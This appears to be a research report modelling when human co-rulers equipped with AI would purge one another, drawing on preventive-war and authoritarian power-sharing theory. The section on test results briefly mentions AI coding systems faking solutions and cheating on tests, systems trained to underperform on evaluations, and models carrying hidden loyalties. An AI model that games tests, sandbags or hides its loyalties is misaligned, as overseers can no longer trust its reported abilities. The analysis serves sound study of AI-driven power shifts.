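| How force depends on capability | Chance after 6 months | Chance after 12 months | Time until the chance has risen by 0.25 |
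|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (m = 0.5) | 0.59 | 0.67 | 19 months |
| Proportional (m = 1) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 9.5 months |
| Square (m = 2) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 4.8 months |

As long as the growth rates stay different, ruler 1 passes the threshold in every row, so uncertainty about m mostly affects the timing. The more doubtful assumption is that ruler 1 can keep doubling its capability twice as often as ruler 2 for a year or more, because ruler 2 may copy its methods and both need chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. To double its capability every three months, ruler 1 would also need large improvements in software.

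Older kinds of force, such as guards and rifles, also slow the shift. Suppose that AI directs only a tenth of each ruler's force at the start and that the rest does not grow. After six months, ruler 1 has 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 units of force and ruler 2 has 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. If each ruler's chance of winning is proportional to their force, ruler 1's chance is only 0.54. But ruler 1's AI-directed force keeps doubling, and the chance reaches 0.75 after about 15 and a half months, only about six months later than if AI directed all of both rulers' force from the start.

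Power can shift much faster if ruler 2 suddenly loses access to a model that it had shared with ruler 1. Suppose that capability doubles every three months and that ruler 2 has to fall back on an open-weight model. If that model is three months behind, ruler 1 immediately becomes twice as capable as ruler 2. With the six-month lag that Barry found for hacking, ruler 1 becomes four times as capable. If force is proportional to capability, ruler 1's chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.67 with the three-month lag and to 0.80 with the six-month lag. If capability doubles only every six months, its chance rises only to 0.59 and 0.67, respectively.

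A decision about who controls the supplier could shift power as much as a year of unequal growth in AI capabilities. Ruler 2 might tolerate every improvement in a shared model but still be ready to fight over who becomes the supplier's new director.

### Why a slow shift may not be safe

Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that even a slow shift in power can cause war if it continues for long enough. A declining side looks beyond the next period, and many small losses can add up to one it would fight to prevent.

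In the earlier example, ruler 1 wins a fight today with probability 0.4, a purge destroys 20 percent of all later revenue, and the discount factor is 0.95 a year. If ruler 1's chance of winning now rises by 0.10 a year for five years, to 0.9, each year's shift is well below the 0.284 at which Powell's condition makes a fight unavoidable, but ruler 2 still does better by striking now. The most ruler 1 could give ruler 2 during those five years is all the revenue, which is worth about 4.5 years' revenue today. After that, ruler 1 could take 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of each year's revenue by force, so it would leave ruler 2 at most 0.28 a year, worth another 4.3 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 8.9 years' revenue to ruler 2, while striking now is worth 9.6.

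The calculation extends Powell's inefficiency condition from one year to T years. No peaceful arrangement can last through the whole rise if

δᵀM1(t+T) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

With T = 1, this is Powell's condition. The right-hand side, the bargaining surplus, stays the same. A slower rise helps only because ruler 2 can collect more revenue before it ends, which the factor δᵀ accounts for. Using the same numbers as before, the table shows how long a rise can take and still make a fight unavoidable.

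| Total rise in ruler 1's chance of winning | Chance at the end | Longest time the rise can take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.66 | 4 months |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 17 months |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4 years |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 6 years |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 8 years |

A slower rise is not necessarily safe, because these limits assume that ruler 1 gives up everything it can in the meantime. If ruler 1 insists on keeping more, ruler 2 will fight over slower shifts too.

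The table also shows why the length of a "period" matters. If ruler 1's chance rises by 0.30 in one year, it rises by only 0.025 a month. Applying Powell's condition to one month at a time would identify no dangerous month, even though applying it to the whole year rules out peace. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that decisions by AI companies already change the competitive balance within weeks and months. Rulers might therefore renegotiate monthly, but this would not help if each agreement could cover only one month's revenue.

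War can also come after a delay. Suppose the forecasts show ruler 1's chance of winning staying at 0.4 for two years and then jumping to 0.7. Ruler 2 has no reason to strike today, because its odds will stay the same until the jump and waiting gives it two more years of revenue undamaged by war. It therefore strikes just before the jump. Two years of peace would not be evidence that the rulers had solved their problem or that ruler 2 doubted the forecasts.

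Slow factories and reluctant organisations would delay a shift in power, but they may not prevent a purge. If ruler 1 needed three years to turn its lead into a force that wins 80 percent of the time, ruler 2 would still have reason to strike before the force was ready. Slow conversion keeps the peace only if ruler 2 can use the time to catch up, or if the delay lets it collect many years' revenue first.

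Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that a faster and more open race between states could be more stable, because the greatest danger comes from a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do. Faster progress could prevent fights that start from misjudgement, but it would make the commitment problem worse, because rulers who saw the shift clearly would have less time to collect concessions before it was complete.

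### Which reasons for calm apply to co-rulers

Fearon's own chapter gives several reasons why advanced AI would not undo nuclear deterrence between states. He begins with the fact that nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict with them to an auction, where the result depends on who will run the greater risk. In a conflict between co-rulers, the stronger side ordinarily still wins.

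To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so even an excellent AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. A purge also happens only once, but ruler 1 has to find only one person, and its security service may have plenty of practice at arrests. Nobody can rehearse seizing ruler 2's AI systems, however, and they might react in ways that no test had revealed.

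Fearon also notes that a cyberattack on a nuclear command system would probably disable it only temporarily. To remove the threat, the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government, which is very hard to do to another state. But when co-rulers work in the same building, a few hours in which the army's drones receive no orders may be enough for one to arrest the other.

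Some of the defences Fearon recommends would work for co-rulers. Ruler 2 could keep its command system off every network and protect its radio links with codes printed on paper. It could toss a coin each evening to decide where to sleep, which no AI could predict. But ruler 2 would still have to attend council meetings and rely on guards and technicians. Fearon says he is not sure what anyone could do about an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who run a nuclear command system. Ruler 1 would not need such an AI if a few of ruler 2's guards would take an ordinary bribe.

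Fearon also makes a more reassuring point. If each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, and both may hesitate to start one. This could restrain co-rulers too, but only while the suspicion is mutual. Fearon allows that a side that could find all the flaws in its own systems and disable its opponent's might gain a great deal in the short run, which is the period that matters in a purge.

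Burdette and Demelash ask which variables would make leaders more or less inclined to attack if rapid AI progress continued, and apply them to three scenarios. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, emphasises that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Fearon's chapter gives leaders of nuclear states good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Rulers 2 and 3 would have fewer such reasons, so the low probability of war that Burdette and Demelash find for states should not reassure them much.

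They also find that an attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI is more likely than an attack to prevent one, which suggests a danger that the council has not yet faced. If followers usually catch up within months, ruler 1's lead may be temporary. When that lead peaks, ruler 1 becomes the one who expects to lose ground, and might attack the others to preserve it.

Suppose that two patient rulers start with equal chances of winning a fight, that ruler 1's chance will rise to 0.8 in six months, and that ruler 2 will catch up six months after that. At the peak, ruler 1 can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of each year's revenue by fighting. Once ruler 2 has caught up, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 by fighting, so it will leave ruler 1 no more than 0.60. Ruler 1 therefore strikes at the peak. Ruler 2 can foresee this. It can expect 0.40 by fighting today but only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if it waits for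 ruler 1's attack, so it strikes first.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the race between states to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Among co-rulers, the advantage need not endure, because a ruler who is far enough ahead for one week can use that week to remove a colleague who was about to catch up.

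## When a ruler's AI growth is chosen or hidden

Ruler 1 partly controls its own rise. It decides how many chips to buy, what to train its systems for and whether to connect them to weapons. Since it knows the others may arrest it for becoming too strong, it might hold back or build in secret.

### Building in plain sight

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built a model of preventive war around this choice. Matthew Kocher explains in Political Violence at a Glance that they think shifts in power large and fast enough to cause a war between states almost always come from a decision to arm. In the 1980s the Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American one, but neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never saw them as security threats. Iran was not gaining economically on the United States, but a decision to build nuclear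 weapons would have transformed its position.

With the two rulers in place of two states, and the numbers of the running example, the game goes like this:

1. Ruler 1 decides whether to build a new AI system. Building costs it the equivalent of 0.08 of each year's revenue, whatever happens later.
2. Ruler 2 may or may not see what ruler 1 has decided.
3. Ruler 2 strikes or waits. The system isn't ready yet, so ruler 1 would still win a fight with a probability of only 0.4.
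4. If ruler 2 waits, the system comes into service and raises ruler 1's chance to 0.8. The two then divide the revenue at the new odds.

Both rulers are patient, a purge destroys a fifth of all later revenue, and ruler 2 makes the offers.

Suppose ruler 2 sees everything. If ruler 1 has started building, ruler 2 can expect 0.48 of each year's revenue by striking, but at most 0.36 by waiting, because ruler 1 will then be able to take 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by force. So ruler 2 strikes, and ruler 1 can expect 0.32 from the fight after spending 0.08 on a system it never used. If ruler 1 builds nothing, ruler 2 leaves it the same 0.32 and keeps 0.68. Ruler 1 therefore doesn't build, and ruler 2 has no reason to strike.

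The commitment problem remains, but it causes no purge because the threat of one stops ruler 1 from growing stronger. Debs and Monteiro conclude that preventive war over a military build-up requires uncertainty. If the declining side can see the whole investment and has time to act before it takes effect, it can deter the other side from investing.

For co-rulers, both conditions are doubtful. A state may need many years to build nuclear weapons, which gives its enemies time to notice and respond. Training an AI system may take months, but copying the finished system to a fleet of drones could take an evening. Ruler 2 also has to organise a purge in the meantime, and in the council of three it needs ruler 3's help. If ruler 3 would refuse for fear of being next, ruler 1 can build openly.

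The threat also works only if ruler 1 can stop building. Its systems may improve as a by-product of work that earns the regime money, in which case stopping would reduce ruler 1's revenue. Ruler 2 could compensate ruler 1 for up to 0.20 a year, because peace without the new system is worth that much more to ruler 2 than a purge. If the loss were larger, ruler 1 would keep building and ruler 2 would strike, even though neither had hidden anything.

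### Striking on suspicion

Now suppose ruler 2 cannot see whether ruler 1 is building. It thinks there is a probability q that a jump of 0.4 is on its way. Waiting will bring it 0.36 a year if the jump is real and 0.68 if it isn't, or 0.68 − 0.32q on average. Striking brings 0.48 either way. Ruler 2 therefore strikes if q is above 0.625. For other numbers, the threshold is

q > d/[Δ(1 − d)].

If ruler 2's estimates are right on average, 37.5 percent of the rulers it suspects at exactly 62.5 percent are building nothing, so up to 37.5 percent of such purges would be mistaken. Ruler 2 would know this beforehand and strike anyway, because striking leaves it better off on average.

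The threshold is lower if ruler 2 has less bargaining power. If the rulers would split the saving from peace equally, ruler 2 strikes at a suspicion of about 31 percent, and more than two-thirds of the purges at that threshold would be mistaken. If ruler 1 would dictate terms, ruler 2 gains nothing from peace beyond what it could take by force, so it strikes at any suspicion.

Less destructive purges have a similar effect. If arresting ruler 1 destroyed only 2 percent of later revenue and ruler 2 made the offers, ruler 2 would strike once its suspicion reached just over 5 percent. AI that made arrests quick and clean would put innocent colleagues in more danger, because rulers would lose very little by arresting one mistakenly.

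Ruler 1 can work this out too. If it expected ruler 2 never to strike, it would build, because the system costs 0.08 and brings a gain of 0.32. But then ruler 2 would want to strike. If ruler 1 expected ruler 2 always to strike, it would not build, and ruler 2 would be purging someone harmless. In the only stable outcome, neither can predict the other. Ruler 1 builds, and ruler 2 strikes, just often enough to leave the other undecided. The table gives the result for jumps of different sizes.

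| Rise in ruler 1's chance of winning | How often ruler 1 builds | How often ruler 2 strikes | Share of purges that hit a ruler who built nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Always | Never | No purges |
| 0.30 | 83% | 67% | 17% |
| 0.40 | 62.5% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 0.60 | 42% | 83% | 58% |

A more effective investment makes ruler 2 more willing to strike, because it has more to lose by guessing wrong. It also makes ruler 1 build less often, because ruler 2 will act on weaker evidence. Together, these effects explain the last column. Rulers in this game build the most frightening systems least often, and these are also the systems over which they most often purge someone by mistake. A jump of 0.20 is too small to make ruler 2 strike, so ruler 1 builds openly.

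Ruler 2 can deter a secret build-up without perfect intelligence. With a jump of 0.4, ruler 1 won't attempt one if ruler 2 would catch it more than 75 percent of the time, because the remaining chance of success is then worth less than the system costs. Weaker surveillance is much less useful, particularly to an innocent ruler 1. Suppose ruler 2 is 80 percent sure that ruler 1 has a secret programme and orders a search that would find half of all such programmes. If the search finds nothing, ruler 2 should still be 67 percent sure, which is enough for a purge.

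### Power gained in small steps

Debs and Monteiro's builder relies entirely on one large, concealed investment. Dictators have more often had to deal with allies who watch them year after year. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models how a dictator can use his position to gain power gradually at his allies' expense. The allies can threaten a coup, but a coup is dangerous, and they see only some of what he does. The appointment of a loyal general, for example, could be a step towards personal rule or a routine promotion. If they let it pass, he is slightly stronger the next time they have to decide.

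The result, in Svolik's terms, can be a contested dictatorship, in which the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the dictator, or an established one, in which he has accumulated too much power for them to do so. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) attributes the dictator's success to the combination of hidden actions and promises that nobody can enforce.

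An extension of Powell's arithmetic shows how ruler 2 can lose its opportunity to purge ruler 1. Suppose ruler 1's chance of winning would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 in ten steps of 0.05. Preventing all ten steps would be worth a fight, but preventing any one of them would not, and ruler 2 isn't sure that the steps are part of a programme. A purge can prevent only future growth, so ruler 2 has less to gain from one after each step it lets pass.

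| Steps already taken | Ruler 1's chance of winning | Growth still to come | How sure ruler 2 must be before it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | It no longer pays to strike |

As ruler 1 takes more steps, ruler 2 gets more evidence but also needs more. Ruler 1 only has to keep ruler 2 unsure about its programme until about the fifth step, after which it can stop pretending. By then ruler 1 would win a fight two times out of three, so ruler 2 does better to accept whatever share it can still get.

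In Debs and Monteiro's game, ruler 2 can therefore safely ignore a jump of 0.20, because nothing follows it, whereas a dictator in Svolik's model becomes unassailable through such small gains. Debs and Monteiro's attacker may mistakenly purge someone who was building nothing, while Svolik's allies are more likely to err by waiting until it is too late to stop the dictator.

Allies can also suspect a dictator wrongly. In Boix and Svolik's model, the regime has good years, when there is revenue to share, and bad years, when there is none. An ally who receives nothing may not know which kind of year it was. If one year in ten is bad and the dictator cheats in one of every twenty good years, an ally who receives nothing should think it about 31 percent likely that the dictator has cheated. Ruler 2 would be in the same position if ruler 1 had promised it some computing time and then reported that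 a cluster had failed. With the same odds, ruler 2 should think it about 31 percent likely that ruler 1 had cheated, even if the report was true.

Which account fits AI better depends on how capability grows. If a new model appears every few months, each somewhat better than the last, the growth resembles Svolik's series of steps. But Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites research in which models trained with more computing power suddenly became able to do tasks they had failed at before. Ruler 1 may not have planned such a jump. The threat of a purge can deter ruler 1 from starting a programme, but it can't prevent unplanned jumps.

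### What a rival can observe

AI is harder to count than missiles because the progress that matters is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, as Sarah Kreps points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks outsiders could still follow much of it by tracking computing capacity, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. This should be easier for a co-ruler than for a foreign government, because ruler 2 sits in the same cabinet, can read the same budget and could have someone count chip deliveries to ruler 1's data centres.

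But chips and electricity are only inputs. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, observe that military and civilian uses of AI are often functionally identical. A data centre that processes tax returns by day could train a system to break into the army's network by night, and the electricity bill wouldn't reveal it. Better methods can also raise capability without new hardware. Suppose ruler 1's computing capacity doubles every nine months and its AI capability doubles every three. After a year, ruler 1 would use about two and a half times as much electricity but be 16 times as capable.

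A ruler may also hide a finished system. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, writes that AI companies sometimes used to hold back a model for many months before release. By September 2025, competition had cut the time they allowed for outside testing to a few days or weeks. Companies that need customers therefore reveal much of what they can do fairly soon, but a ruler with no customers can keep its best system secret indefinitely and show its co-rulers the previous one.

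Theft can make AI growth harder to hide. Brundage cites a finding by experts at RAND, an American research organisation, that leading AI companies were years away from being able to defend against skilled state hackers. If ruler 1's laboratory is as poorly defended, ruler 2 may know what it contains. However, ruler 2 would need good hackers, and ruler 1's systems are getting better at hacking. Ruler 2 is therefore likely to see less of ruler 1's progress as ruler 1 pulls ahead, which is when ruler 2 has the most reason to look.

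Test results can understate or overstate what a ruler's AI system can do. Scores will be too low if ruler 1 submits a weaker version or trains its system to fail particular questions. They can also be too low without any deception, if the testers don't know how to get the best out of the system. Scores can be too high because, as Brundage notes, AI systems sometimes write code that looks like a solution without solving the problem, and users had caught widely available coding systems cheating. A system that has learned to do well on tests in this way may perform worse than ruler 1 expects during a purge.

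Even an accurate score would not tell the rulers who would win. Goldstein makes this point about a war between AI systems and humanity. A benchmark may show what percentage of multiple-choice questions a system gets right, but nobody knows how to convert that into a percentage chance of victory. It is the first of seven reasons he gives for thinking that the two sides would misjudge each other, and four more apply to co-rulers with little change:

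- The fighting would be largely digital, and there is little experience of conflicts of that kind.
- The two sides would have no earlier war with each other to learn from.
- Nobody fully understands how AI systems reach their decisions.
- A system that behaves predictably in tests may do something surprising in a new situation, and a purge would be one.

The other two reasons, that the opponents are made of different materials and think at different speeds, matter less when both sides are people with AI systems. Goldstein also considers the objection that if AI is equally hard for everyone to assess, the two sides may make the same mistakes and so agree about the odds. He answers that humans and AI systems would analyse the evidence differently. That answer is weaker for three politicians with similar training and advisers. But ruler 1 has used its own systems every day and the others have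 not, so the rulers' errors are unlikely to match.

Goldstein expects bluffing to have an unusually large effect in these conditions, because rulers have so little solid knowledge to check a bluff against. A rising ruler could benefit from playing down its future growth and exaggerating its present strength at the same time. Suppose ruler 1's real chance of winning is 0.4 and everyone expects it to reach 0.8. If ruler 1 can convince ruler 2 that the chance is already 0.6, ruler 2 will think only 0.20 of growth remains. Ruler 2 then expects to get 0.32 a year from striking and 0.36 from waiting, so it waits, and it gives ruler 1 more in the meantime. A ruler 2 who understands this will distrust claims of high present strength as well as claims of low future growth.

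### Beliefs that are wrong

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration believed that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme, and they explain the war as a strike on this false suspicion. Replies to the article in Political Violence at a Glance dispute this on opposite grounds. One reader cites reports that a senior CIA official had told the administration in 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. The political scientist David Lake, whom Kocher quotes, objects that everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing them. Kocher replies to the reader that officials may have distrusted the source or found other evidence more persuasive.

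Lake's objection is the more serious one for the theory. The attackers in Debs and Monteiro's game know that they may be wrong, and they are wrong about as often as they expect to be. The game doesn't cover leaders who are certain and mistaken. If Lake is right, the share of mistaken purges could exceed the 37.5 percent in the example. If ruler 2 were always sure but right only half the time, half of its purges would be mistakes.

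In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller defines a preventive attack as an attempt to halt a rival's "real or imagined" progress. Leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a bad forecast can lead to a purge. An intelligence chief who raises an estimate from 55 to 65 percent, perhaps only to avoid blame for missing something, moves ruler 2 across the threshold. In the council, the chief may work for ruler 3, whose police run the surveillance network and who may have other reasons to want ruler 1 gone.

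Honest experts also disagree about timing. Among contributors to the 2025 volume, Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Mueller did not expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or outperforms people across a broad range of important tasks, before the 2030s. Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. Part of the spread comes from their different definitions. Still, ruler 2 might have felt that it had to act within months if Brundage advised it, but would have seen no urgency if Kreps did.

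Wrong beliefs can also prevent conflict. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach the goal first, because they expect China to make better use of the technology or doubt that Washington could control what a private company had built. Ruler 2 might similarly believe that ruler 1 will never get its systems to work outside the laboratory. If ruler 2 is wrong, it will find out too late to act.

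Kreps argues that uncertainty is the main danger, citing the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But neither attacked the other, so the period is better evidence that uncertainty causes crises than that it causes preventive war.

In the running example, the effect of revealing ruler 1's AI growth to ruler 2 depends on the timing. If ruler 2 can already observe ruler 1 when ruler 1 decides whether to build, neither ruler builds or strikes. Once a build-up may have begun, the effect depends on how suspicious ruler 2 was. If ruler 2 thought a hidden jump was 70 percent likely, it would have purged ruler 1 for certain, so learning the truth prevents a purge in the 30 percent of cases where there was no jump. If it thought the jump was only 50 percent likely, it would have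 waited, so learning the truth leads to a purge half the time. A ruler 1 that has secretly built up therefore has good reason to refuse inspections, and ruler 2 has good reason to treat a refusal as evidence of a build-up.

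## What could make a rising ruler's restraint credible

If ruler 1 had no secret programme, it would welcome inspections, but inspectors can only report what it has today. Ruler 2 has a reason to strike because of what ruler 1 could take next year. To remove that reason, ruler 1 must either limit its future strength or arrange to lose more than it would gain by using that strength.

Most of the examples below use the same numbers. Both rulers are patient, a purge destroys a fifth of all later revenue, and ruler 1's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Ruler 2 can expect 0.48 of each year's revenue by striking now and at most 0.44 by waiting, so it strikes, and ruler 1 can expect 0.32.

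### Giving strength away

Ruler 1 might make its restraint credible by handing over some of the strength it is about to gain. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that most models of preventive war let the two sides bargain over the spoils but not over power. In his model they bargain over both. Two states meet twice, and each time one of them proposes how to divide territory and military resources. The resources each side holds after the first meeting determine its chance of winning a war at the second. Chadefaux proves that the two never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising side can always give up enough to make its later demands tolerable. Fearon had mentioned this possibility in 1995 without working it out.

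In the example, ruler 1 has to keep its chance of winning from rising above 0.65. Suppose that this chance equals its share of the combined force, and that it would have 7 of 10 units next year. If ruler 1 hands half a unit to ruler 2, about 7 percent of its own force, it can secure 0.52 of each year's revenue instead of 0.32. If it scrapped units instead, it would have to give up about a fifth of its force, because scrapping units doesn't also strengthen ruler 2.

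States have made such bargains. The United States had the fastest-growing large navy after the First World War, but in Washington in 1922 it agreed with four other powers to limit their fleets. The treaty required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux argues that tension with Britain had been serious, though nobody can show that the two would otherwise have fought. He adds that most restraint leaves no record, since a state that expects trouble may never start building. That is plausible, but makes his theory hard to test.

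Some of these bargains harm a third party. When Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria around 1770, the powers restored the balance by giving Austria part of Poland. Rulers 1 and 2 could likewise keep their balance by dividing ruler 3's forces between them.

In other bargains, rivals share control of the resources their power depends on. In 1951 France and Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority, which let Germany's economy grow but gave early warning if either country began to rearm. Co-rulers could similarly put chips and electricity under a joint office. The French and German authority could impose fines but had no force of its own to collect them, and a joint office would have the same weakness.

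AI can make it harder for a rising ruler to preserve the balance by handing over chips. Suppose that two rulers start out equal, and that the productivity of each chip doubles every three months for ruler 1 and every six months for ruler 2. To stay level with ruler 2, ruler 1 could keep only a third of all the chips after six months, a fifth after a year and about 6 percent after two years. Ruler 1 would presumably refuse long before then. Chadefaux lists knowledge among the things a state can't hand over, but he thinks this seldom matters, because knowledge is useful only together with weapons or territory, which a state can hand over. That argument is less reassuring if software improves this fast.

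Giving ruler 2 a copy of each new model would work better. Unlike a navy that hands over a ship, ruler 1 would keep every model it shared and give up only its lead. But ruler 2 would have to believe that the copy was complete, that no newer version existed, and that the model had no hidden loyalty to ruler 1.

Chips also earn money, so a ruler who gives them up to limit its power loses income too. Chadefaux shows that bargaining can then fail if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side. An ageing ruler 1 may refuse to give up revenue it wants now, while a younger ruler 2 worries about decades of weakness.

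Who receives the power also matters. Chadefaux's three-player model leaves out alliances, but the model of ruling coalitions by Acemoglu and colleagues can account for them. In the council where the three rulers have powers of 5, 4 and 3, ruler 1 is about to reach 8 and could then expel both colleagues. If it gave away 1 unit, it would have 7 of 15, short of a majority.

- If ruler 2 receives the unit, the powers become 7, 5 and 3. Rulers 2 and 3 could expel ruler 1, but ruler 2 would then expel ruler 3. Ruler 3 therefore refuses, and all three stay.
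- If ruler 3 receives it, the powers become 7, 4 and 4. Rulers 2 and 3 are now equal, so neither can expel the other, and together they have 8 of 15. They expel ruler 1.

Ruler 1 would lose its place by being generous to its weakest colleague, and it might also lose its followers. In 1930, an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason. Officers of ruler 1's intelligence service might also regard it as treason if their chief gave away their best systems.

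### Small steps and sudden jumps

A concession that both sides accept today can help one of them demand more later. Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models two states that divide territory in every period, where each division sets the odds of winning a war in the next period. State 1 proposes each division, and state 2 accepts it or fights. Fearon shows that state 1 can always find a demand small enough that accepting it is no worse for state 2 than fighting, even though further concessions would follow. The result assumes that neither state likes gambling, that they can divide the territory as finely as they want, and that a small change in territory changes the odds only slightly.

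Fearon's result is compatible with Krainin's finding that even a slow shift in power can cause a war if it lasts long enough, because Krainin assumes that power shifts whatever the two sides agree. In Fearon's model, only the concessions shift power, so state 1 can slow the process by asking for less. Rulers who want to benefit from Fearon's result therefore have to bring the growth of AI itself under their agreement.

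Peace in this model doesn't mean that both sides survive. Let x be ruler 1's share of the chips, p(x) its chance of winning with that share, and c the cost of a fight to ruler 2. If ruler 1 makes the offers and ruler 2 is indifferent to risk, a division lasts only when

x = p(x) + c(1 − δ).

Ruler 1 keeps demanding more if its share is below the right-hand side. The table applies this rule with a discount factor of 0.95 and a fight that costs ruler 2 two years' revenue. The rulers' odds of winning may depend on the square root of their computing power or on its square, as in the discussion of how AI turns into force.

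| How force depends on chips | Ruler 1's share at the start | Ruler 1's share in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | Anything up to about 98% | About 71% |
| Square | Above 39% | Everything |
| Square | Below 39% | About 12% |

If extra chips add little force, the two rulers settle on a stable division from almost any starting point, but if they add a lot, one ruler takes everything from the other a little at a time. With these numbers the process is slow, and from an even start ruler 1 would at first gain only about a quarter of a percentage point a year. A state that shrinks this way can give up the last of its territory without a war, but a co-ruler who gives up the last of its guards may be killed, so ruler 2 would probably fight before it lost them all.

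Large jumps in power are more dangerous. Fearon's example is a river or mountain range, where a foothold on the far side suddenly makes an attack much easier. The equivalent for co-rulers might be a single model that can break into any network and lets whoever has it win 90 percent of the time.

- If ruler 1 keeps the model, it can take 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by force. That leaves ruler 2 at most 0.28, against 0.48 from striking today.
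- If ruler 1 hands it over, ruler 2 can take 0.72. That leaves ruler 1 at most 0.28, against 0.32 from fighting today.

A ruler who will have to go without the model would rather fight. Chadefaux gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example. But both rulers can have the same software, unlike a bomb or a mountain range. If they received the model at the same moment, the odds might stay close to today's. They could also make jumps smaller by buying chips in small lots and by letting ruler 2 test each new ability before ruler 1 uses it. None of these measures works for an ability that appears unexpectedly in ruler 1's laboratory.

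### Councils, parties and shared arms

Ruling groups have long relied on institutions to restrain their strongest member. Boix and Svolik argue that councils, parties and legislatures help mainly by revealing information. If the dictator reports the accounts regularly, his allies can tell whether a shortfall came from a bad year or from theft, so they need not threaten rebellion every time he says there is no money.

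Suppose three years in ten are bad, the allies should get 40 percent of a good year's revenue, and the discount factor is 0.95. By their formulas, a dictator without a council then keeps his promise only if a rebellion would have at least a 7 percent chance of succeeding. A council that reveals the true revenue lowers that threshold to 5 percent. Below 5 percent, he cheats even though the allies can see it. A rebellion against ruler 1 might well have less than a 5 percent chance if ruler 1's machines had replaced its guards.

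Boix and Svolik illustrate the point with the Soviet Politburo. After Stalin became strong enough to rule alone, its formal rules hardly changed, but he decided who attended, when they met and what they discussed. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was in poor health and often away from Moscow, the other leaders met about forty times a year and set up committees with clear rules. This suggests that the balance of power mattered more than the rules, though one country's history can't prove this.

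Myerson (2008) gives institutions a larger role. In his model, a leader's promises to supporters become credible when he organises them into a court that could bring about his downfall. The supporters talk to each other there, so cheating one alarms them all. Boix and Svolik doubt that shared expectations decide whether a rebellion happens when the stakes are so high, and put more weight on how power is distributed. For co-rulers, both accounts imply that a court can bring ruler 1 down only while ruler 1 needs the people in it.

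Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, count a deal as power sharing only if it divides the spoils and shifts enough power that breaking the deal would hurt the ruler. Oil-rich Arabian monarchies give their citizens well-paid public jobs, but the jobs don't help anyone resist the monarch. A pension for ruler 2 would likewise provide money without sharing power.

The shift in power also has to happen before ruler 1 can stop it. *A comment on Powell and formal models of power sharing* (Paine, 2024) describes Powell's finding that where institutions are weak, rulers are likely to block the reforms they have promised. If the other side expects this, it rejects the deal. Meng and colleagues compare this to a Catch-22, since rulers can create strong institutions only if they already have them.

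Suppose ruler 1 promises that a joint board will take over its data centres next spring and hold its chance of winning at 0.4. If ruler 1 blocks the board, its chance rises to 0.7. Assuming the rulers split the saving from peace equally, ruler 2 gets 0.58 a year if the board takes over and 0.34 if ruler 1 blocks it. Ruler 2 can expect 0.48 by striking today, so it should reject the promise if it thinks ruler 1 is more than about 42 percent likely to block the board.

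When institutions can't enforce a deal, ruler 2 may be able to deter ruler 1 from cheating by keeping its own forces and its own copy of the AI. But ruler 2 could also use those forces to attack. In Chad, a 1979 deal divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among three warring factions. The defence minister used his troops against the government and won in 1982.

Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, asks when a ruler would rather face a revolt than share power. In his model, sharing power guarantees the opposition a minimum income but also raises its chance of winning a revolt. The ruler makes the offers, so in peace he keeps everything except what the opposition could expect from revolting. In this report's symbols, his formulas imply that the ruler prefers to fight when

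Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is now the rise in the opposition's chance of winning. This is the condition for a preventive strike with the roles reversed. By sharing power, the ruler would turn himself into the declining side, and at d = 0.2 he refuses any deal that would raise the opposition's chance by more than 0.25.

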